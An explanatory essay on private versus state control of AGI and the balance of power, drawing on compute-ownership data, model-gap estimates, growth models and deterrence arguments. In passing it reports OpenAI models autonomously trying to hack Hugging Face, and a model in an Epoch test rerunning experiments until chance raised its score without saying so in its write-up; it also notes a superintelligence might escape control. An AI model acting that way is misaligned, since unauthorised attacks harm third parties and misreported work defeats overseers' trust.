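# Private or State Control of Artificial General Intelligence and the Global Balance of Power

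## What it means to control AGI, and who controls the leading models now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all such work. Either could give whoever controls it a large economic and military advantage, and so upset the balance of power, in which no state is strong enough to impose its will on all the others. Much may depend on who controls it, because a private firm, a government and a body owned jointly by several countries would have different aims and answer to different people.

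The leading models of December 2026 are the closest to AGI that anyone has released, so the organisations that control them are the obvious candidates to control AGI. They may lose that position, since a government can buy a company or give it orders.

Control of a model depends on its weights and on compute. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model, so whoever copies them has the model. The explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the file for one large model at several hundred gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Data centres can't be copied, and someone who steals the weights can't run the model without chips. The organisation that trains a model and holds its weights is its developer. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model,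 which is then called closed, while others publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight.

### Four things that "control" can mean

Owning a developer means holding shares that carry a claim on its profits and a say in who runs it. Directing its work means deciding what it trains, what safeguards it uses, and when it releases the result. The power to forbid a use is narrower. A government can have it through law, and a developer can have it through its terms of service and the refusals built into its models. People can get access to the best model by paying for it or downloading it, without having any power over the developer.

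These can sit with four different parties, as they did with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Investors own Moonshot. Its managers directed the work and attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. The White House neither owned the model nor directed the work, but within a week of the release it was hinting at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which relays an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Access went to anyone with the hardware, but most people who download the weights cannot run them. The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for serving it needs 64 or more AI chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains.

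In the same month, developers' restrictions on their own models kept an American company from using them to defend itself against a cyberattack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models, acting autonomously, tried to hack into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face asked closed American frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM, a less capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

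### Private, state and shared control

Under private control, a company decides how the AI is trained, used and sold, within the law of its host government, the one with legal authority where the developer is based. Under state control, a government makes those decisions, whether or not it owns the developer. Under shared ownership, several countries own the developer together and have to agree on who directs it.

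Whether control of AGI is private or state depends on who directs the developer, not on who owns it. A government could own all of a developer's shares but let its managers make the decisions, or it could dictate each release without owning any shares.

Most real arrangements fall between private and state control. A government may hold a minority stake or a veto, or buy so much that it can set terms. It could also merge the leading developers into a single project while leaving private shareholders in place. China supports Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, partly through an $8 billion state fund, as @IT reports, while the companies build and sell the models. Other governments sponsor "sovereign AI", the chipmaker Nvidia's term for compute that non-American states support or facilitate in their national interest. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but the research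 group Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, appear to own most of them.

### Who leads in December 2026

The leading developers are all companies, and the most advanced are American. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on a fixed index that the engineer Sebastian Raschka uses to compare models released at different times, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. An earlier Anthropic model had reached that level 93 days before.

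Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the top developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent |
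| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, its parent |

The estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and the developer with the most compute does not necessarily have the best model. Anthropic was probably third in hardware but had the top-scoring model a year later. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Google and, more recently, SpaceX, both of which compete with it directly. A competitor that supplies a developer's hardware has leverage over it even without owning a share of it.

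The largest and best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, so open models and Chinese models are about equally far behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates the lag at four months on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, found a lag of 4.4 months using a different set of tests. In May, the American government's evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model they had tested, to be about eight months behind, with the gap growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares that finding with an independent index on which the gap has held fairly steady.

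Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

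The gap looks larger in cyberattack, which matters to militaries and intelligence services. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that estimate with Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later, which it treats as a sign of how fast Chinese models were advancing.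 On this test, at least, the estimate held up reasonably well.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use or test. A company that holds back its best model is further ahead than public rankings show, and its rivals can only guess by how much.

Chinese models already lead in use, though not in ability. Their share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures relayed by @IT. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

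### Who owns the compute

The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 machines that came into operation between 2019 and early 2025. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from under 40% to about 80% over that period. The public share, which includes universities as well as governments, fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines of mixed ownership made up the rest. By country, the United States had about 75% in March 2025 and China about 15%. American machines together had 17 times the power of those in the European Union.

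The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it is probably still usable for comparing the shares held by companies and governments. Governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is likely to be mostly private, and the true private share higher than in the dataset.

Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It found 72% of the computing power in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips made there, and about 18% in all other countries. Epoch AI also finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at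 just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggled chips may account for a third of China's total compute.

A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own soil, and it can give orders to a company based there even when the company's data centre is abroad. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and owned by companies based there. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the leading AI chips.

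Epoch's ownership data classify chips by company, not by sector, so they give only an upper limit on how much governments own. The five American giants hold 71% and Chinese buyers 5%, which leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including SpaceX, smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, ordinary businesses, universities and every government outside China. The biggest public-sector machines are small by industry standards. In May 2025 the largest known one, El Capitan at America's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. No government appears in any of these rankings as the developer of a leading model.

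### Why companies got there first

The atomic bomb came out of the Manhattan Project, a wartime American government programme, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for it, since only the government could lawfully buy a bomb. AI might have begun in a similar way, since as late as 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputers were government machines for scientific research, led by the American energy department's Summit. Then companies found that they could sell what such machines produced. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better hardware, which produced more capable models, which attracted customers and further investment. Summit cost about $200 million, while Colossus, the leader by March 2025, cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI notes that the industry's spending on AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Companies can raise this money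 without asking a legislature.

Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, that the models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. Around 70% of new PhDs in AI now go to industry, up from about a fifth two decades ago. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

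### Public against private

Chesterman suggests, based on this history, that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between the West and China or rich and poor countries, as commentators usually describe it. AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power away from governments. States hesitate to regulate for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and when they do go to court, the companies' lawyers outmatch theirs. Chesterman compares today's firms to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He concedes that they have nothing like its economic or military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater.

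China does not fit neatly into a division between private and state control. Its government treats open-weight models as a means to its goal of AI supremacy by 2030 and funds the companies that make them, so the aims of the state and the companies largely align. Chesterman acknowledges that authoritarian governments can co-opt technology companies, but sees this mostly as outsourcing state functions such as surveillance. That account seems too narrow for China, whose industrial policy extends to the models themselves.

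The compute figures fit both maps, because computing power moved from public to private hands and towards the United States at the same time. Britain, Germany and Japan mattered in supercomputing while governments bought the machines, but became less important once the buyers were cloud companies, the biggest of which were American. A later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), gives states more credit. It argues that a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it (the power to direct, in the terms used above), while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves (the power to forbid).

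The dispute over Kimi K3 fits that description closely. After the White House hinted at a ban, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models. Microsoft, IBM and France's Mistral were among the signatories, Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and within the week 235 companies had signed. American firms were opposing their own government over the right to use Chinese models, which is difficult to explain as a contest between East and West. But the companies could only petition the White House, which had the power to impose the ban.

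## How a lead in AI could become power over other countries

Some people think even a lead of a few months in AI, like America's over China, could eventually let one country dominate another. In their scenario, AI speeds up AI research, and the leader pulls further ahead. It then turns its better AI into wealth and military strength, and its rivals lose the means to resist.

For a lead in AI to become power over other countries, AI must first speed up whatever is holding research back, which may not be the part it is good at. If developers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, an AI that writes code instantly will help them only a little. For the lead to widen, the leader must also get more of this help than its rivals do. A rival that can rent the leader's model, or build one nearly as good a few months later, gets much of the same benefit.

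A country with better AI still needs factories, energy and raw materials to increase its economic output. Weapons research might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but the country would still have to build the factories to make it and train an army to use it. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects this process to involve thousands of small, contested decisions. He suggests that the biggest military gain may go to whichever country uses AGI to overhaul its arms industry, and that this depends more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

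AI can be used most directly in cyber operations, because the attack is itself software. American models can already complete attacks that Kimi K3 can't, so a gap of months can determine whether a country has a capability at all. But a defender with comparable AI can find and patch the same vulnerabilities. An attacker that could patch its own vulnerabilities while disabling the enemy's communications would gain a great deal, at least in the short run, though Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

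The case that a lead in AI could bring power through persuasion is weaker. If an AI could persuade most of a population of any view its owner liked, nobody could do much about it. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

### The first developer as a world government

*AGI and World Government* traces the full path from a lead in AI to power over other countries. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the note in January 2026 as work in progress.

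The argument rests on the assumption that developers solve alignment, meaning they can make an AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. The first project to build AGI then has to decide whose instructions the AI follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which could also rewrite the document that sets out how the AI should behave. If an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI does the research that improves AI, the project soon becomes the only one with superintelligence. Forethought thinks the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

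Such a project would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the rest of the world. It would in effect be a world government, whatever its legal status. It could still give power back, for example by publishing the weights, but nobody could force it to.

How likely a lead in AI is to become power over other countries depends on three conditions. Progress has to be fast enough that others can't catch up or step in. It has to last, because a short burst would leave the leader with AI only somewhat better than everyone else's. And it has to be concentrated, meaning the leading project can keep improving its AI without relying on outsiders. Forethought claims only that current evidence can't rule out an explosion in AI progress that meets all three conditions. It also describes a possible future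 in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

Concentration looks like the hardest condition to meet at present, because the leading developers depend on rented hardware and Taiwanese chips. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that chip factories need, until the leader shared its model weights. They would have less to withhold if an intelligence explosion came purely from better algorithms running on chips the project already had. A company is also less likely than a state to gain this kind of power, since its own government could seize it first.

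### What a few months' lead is worth

If a leader is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
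| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The middle rows come from measurements. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this length doubled every seven months in METR's original trend and about every 3.5 months among more recent models. AI developers focus most on coding, so other abilities may be improving more slowly. A model that can handle tasks 3.3 times as long also does not make an army 3.3 times as strong.

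The formula treats the lead as fixed in months. That is reasonable if each developer speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level, because the follower then takes the same path later. But if the follower can rent the leader's AI, both speed up at the same time and the lead in months shrinks. With a doubling time of one year, a six-month lead is a 1.4-fold advantage. If the doubling time then falls to a month for both developers, the advantage is still 1.4-fold, but the follower is only two weeks behind.

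Alternatively, only the leader might speed up. Suppose two developers start with equal capability, and one doubles its capability every month while the other still takes a year to do so. After six months, the faster one is 45 times as capable as its rival, which would need another five and a half years at its old pace to reach the same point. A small initial lead could produce so large a gap only if it triggered an acceleration that the rival couldn't share.

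### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks looking for such an acceleration, using staff interviews and internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

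METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed how uncertain that number was, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at the company were using the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic similarly says in *When AI builds itself* that its own finding, that engineers were producing eight times as much code a day, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

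The estimated doubling in the pace of progress could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. The pace could also soon rise if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

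Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Governments would have had trouble noticing the acceleration on their own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted.

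In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could do AI research without human researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a better method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

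Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Sol did not mention this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper scored higher, but still below the human method.

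This was a single task, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. But the newer models also fall short on some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

METR's and Epoch's results are compatible, because AI can double the speed of research without being able to replace the researchers. If AI did half the work instantly and left the rest to people, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work, including much of the choosing and checking that it did badly in Epoch's test. So the first link in the chain already holds in a mild form. The evidence for the second link is thinner, because METR studied only Anthropic, whose competitors also use AI in their research and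 may have sped up just as much.

### How quickly one economy could outgrow the rest

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, as the United States roughly does, and AI raises its growth to 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. The country would reach half of world output in about 4.7 years and 90% in about 14. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. To reach half of world output, the ratio has to triple, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.26 years.

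*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy at 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks rule out high confidence. In simulations by the American research institute RAND, the effect is far smaller, with fully autonomous AI adding an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth compared with AI that only assists people. If one country added all of this to growth of 3% a year while the others stayed at 3%, it would need about 30 years to pass half of world output.

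Half is an important threshold, for reasons that Tom Davidson gives in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output, so that growth itself kept speeding up. In his simplified model the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

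Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy that starts twice as big as another grows twice as fast, and by the time the larger economy has doubled, it is three times as big as the other. Eventually the largest economy produces nearly all output.

Countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy, so if the United States stood alone with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could plausibly give the country that share. Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

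No country can make advanced chips alone, so breaking off trade would be expensive. But if doing so cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still produce more than half of the world's total, and its lead would keep growing. It might then use that lead to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes. Other countries might eventually match its technology, but it would still own most of the energy and materials. Davidson acknowledges that the space scenario is very speculative.

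### Slow adoption

These growth figures depend on firms and governments putting better AI to use quickly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that led in inventing them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly.

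If they are right, the leader's economy won't be growing at 30% within five years, and which country has the best developer matters less than how well each country uses the AI available to it. American businesses that run cheap Chinese models, for example, would strengthen the American economy.

The usual reply to the argument that adoption will be slow is that people had to learn to use earlier technologies, whereas AGI could do much of the learning and reorganising itself. Davidson imagines superintelligent American systems teaching workers in German factories to build robots with the machines they already have. That would speed up adoption, but the robots would be in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American developer that wanted to make the most money from AGI would spread its benefits abroad. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle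 to cyberattack, which a small organisation can carry out without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AGI.

### Copying and theft

Davidson thinks the most serious objection to his argument is that rivals can copy the leader. They can imitate what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. In AI, DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that performed better when it did more computation before answering, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

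In the growth example, even a modest amount of copying greatly reduces the leader's gains. If everyone else reaches 30% growth two years after the leader, the leader's share of world output stops rising at about 35%. If the delay is four months, like the present gap between open and closed models, its share stays below 27%.

A government could try to lengthen the delay by banning sales abroad of AI and the products AI designs. Its own companies would resist because they would lose revenue. Davidson doubts the United States would do this to every other country, but thinks it and its allies might extend today's chip export controls to shut authoritarian countries out of AGI. A small group that had seized power in Washington might go further.

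A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying will get much harder once AIs do the research, because no human will know the important secrets, leaving nobody to bribe, and because a developer with much better AI should be able to keep hackers out. This is persuasive for secrets inside the laboratory, but it doesn't apply to products that customers can study. Spies would also need to succeed only once to steal the model's weights.

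How much a thief gains by stealing an AI model depends on how fast AI is progressing. If capability doubles every year, a stolen model that is three months old is 84% as capable as the leader's newest. If it doubles every month, the stolen model is only an eighth as capable. Theft therefore narrows the gap most when progress is slow, but the gap isn't decisive then anyway. In an intelligence explosion, the thief would need to keep stealing or use the stolen model to start its own. The thief also needs chips, and China has far fewer than the United States.

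### Nuclear weapons

Fearon argues that even if the leader in AI kept its secrets and outgrew everyone else, it couldn't conquer a rival that had nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army, and so on its population and economy. Now a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

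AGI could overturn this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves by tossing coins, which no AI can predict. A missile shield wouldn't stop weapons brought in by other routes. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why they couldn't do the same with small nuclear bombs. His one real exception is an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's main problems.

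Fearon concedes that countermeasures take time to build. A superintelligence that did decades of weapons research in months might strike before they were ready. But delays hurt the attacker more, because it needs a set of new systems to work perfectly the first time, while the defender needs only a few of its existing warheads to survive the strike.

His argument is weaker if the leading country doesn't want to invade. A country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, and a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's rapid economic growth would not be very believable. North Korea is secure but poor, and it has little influence over how the rest of the world develops. Russia or China could end up in the same position, protected from conquest by nuclear weapons while someone else decides nearly everything outside their borders.

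Only nine countries have nuclear weapons to protect them. The rest depend on allies or on being left alone. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AGI might also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

Leaders may also act on fears that Fearon thinks are unfounded. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states worried about losing their deterrent could be quick to strike in a crisis, even if no rival could disarm them.

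### When it matters who is in control

Who controls AI matters most if progress is fast, lasting and concentrated enough to give one project a lead that no one else can close. Outside checks would then no longer work, so the world would depend on the aims of a company's board, a president or a council of allied governments, and on whatever checks existed inside the project. This assumes that the project can control its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might escape human control and dominate the world itself, in which case it would matter much less which project built it.

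Whether a company or a government controls AGI also matters if the leader is a year or two ahead and others can copy it. A company makes money by selling its AI abroad, which helps other countries catch up. A government can give up that money to keep its lead, and it has the legal power to stop its companies from selling. State control could therefore produce a wider gap between countries than private control would, even with the same technology and the same lead. The difference would matter most to countries without nuclear weapons.

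Who controls AGI matters little for the balance of power between countries if rivals match each advance within months and economies take decades to absorb it. The measured pace of progress is still much closer to that scenario than to an intelligence explosion, since a six-month lead gives about three times the capability, not 64 times. But Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in about a year, and almost nobody outside the company could see it happening.

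## When a company is in control

A company with the best AI would have the model's weights, the staff who could build the next version, and owned or rented compute to run the model. It would also write the instructions the model follows and choose who may use it. A fairly small organisation can control all of this. Anthropic, the current leader, employed about 5,300 people at the end of September, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's initial public offering.

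If nobody else sold anything as good, the company would gain a lot of leverage from choosing its customers. It could supply one bank, army or country and refuse another, or keep its newest model for its own use. Customers that had rebuilt their work around the model couldn't easily leave, so a threat to withdraw it would worry ministries as well as businesses. Rival developers would weaken that threat. According to *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), AI companies already build government platforms, military technology and sovereign AI with states, and some have begun to make geopolitical decisions that states used to make.

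The company could also change what its model tells people. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that companies may use their own AI to turn the public against restrictions, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Fearon's doubts about mass persuasion apply here too, but a company that wants to block a law needs to persuade only some legislators, which is much easier than persuading most of the public.

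### What the company would still need

An AI company can't do much without other people's chips, electricity and land. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its cloud contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, and it must pay these amounts even if it doesn't use the computing power.

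Some of these suppliers also own shares in Anthropic. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares privately. These shareholders would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off, but the American government could order the American ones to do it.

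The company also needs permits to build data centres and connect them to the grid. It needs courts to enforce its contracts and punish anyone who steals its weights, and a state to deter foreign spies and armies. Even its legal form comes from a government. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

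AGI could reduce some of this dependence by earning money, designing chips or defending the company's networks. But the power stations and chip factories would still be in places a government could reach.

### Revenue and federal spending

The American government spent about $7.01 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, or $19.2 billion a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which would pay for about 21 hours of that spending. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a figure for OpenAI, from a source who spoke to Reuters in October. Alphabet is much larger than either company, but most of its revenue comes from advertising.

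| Company | Revenue at a yearly rate | Days of federal spending it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 3.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | 2.6 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $403 billion | 21 |

Anthropic has little money to spare for a contest with a government. It has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, about what the federal government spends in a week, but $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A government can also raise taxes and borrow on a scale that no company can match.

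The gap could close quickly if AI transformed the economy. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. At that pace, it would pass today's federal spending in about three years. Revenue is very unlikely to keep growing that fast unless the whole economy also grows explosively, because customers would run out of money.

These figures are better for predicting who would win an open confrontation than who would get their way in Congress, because a company can afford a formidable lobbying campaign long before it can afford anything like an army.

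### Whether its government could stop it

Forethought's note on world government argues that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up dominating the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. A government-led project has no such authority above it.

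The claim about force holds for now, because AI companies have no armies and police can reach their offices. The claim would become doubtful if AI could supply force, through cyberattacks or robots, or if the government's own forces came to rely on the company's models. A defence ministry that needed a company's AI to protect its networks would have to think hard before raiding that company.

The government is less certain to notice in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from outside, one serving customers looks much like one running AI research. Barnett warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. METR did detect the acceleration at Anthropic, but it had the company's cooperation and needed eleven weeks. If capability were doubling every month, it would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

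Governments could learn more about companies' progress at fairly low cost. Barnett suggests making companies report their models' capabilities, protecting whistleblowers, and stationing inspectors inside developers, as America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Whistleblowers would be less useful if AI took over most of the research, because a handful of executives might then be the only people who knew how far the company had got.

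Officials who had all the data might still misread it. Barnett points out that nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do, or measure reliably whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after a company has crossed it. Chesterman cites an older version of this problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control is expensive. Barnett recommends acting before the evidence is clear. That is reasonable for inspections, which do little harm if the alarm is false, but a government that seized its best AI company by mistake could do lasting damage to its own economy and its lead over other countries.

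The assumption that a government would be free to act looks weakest over the long run. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. Meanwhile the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people would come to depend on AI, so interrupting it would do more and more harm. Barnett treats company influence as reversible and public dependence as hard to reverse, and thinks each makes the other worse. Stock market listings could make it even harder for a government to act. Anthropic may soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100, and funds that track the index would then buy its shares for millions of savers, who would lose money if the government seized the company cheaply.

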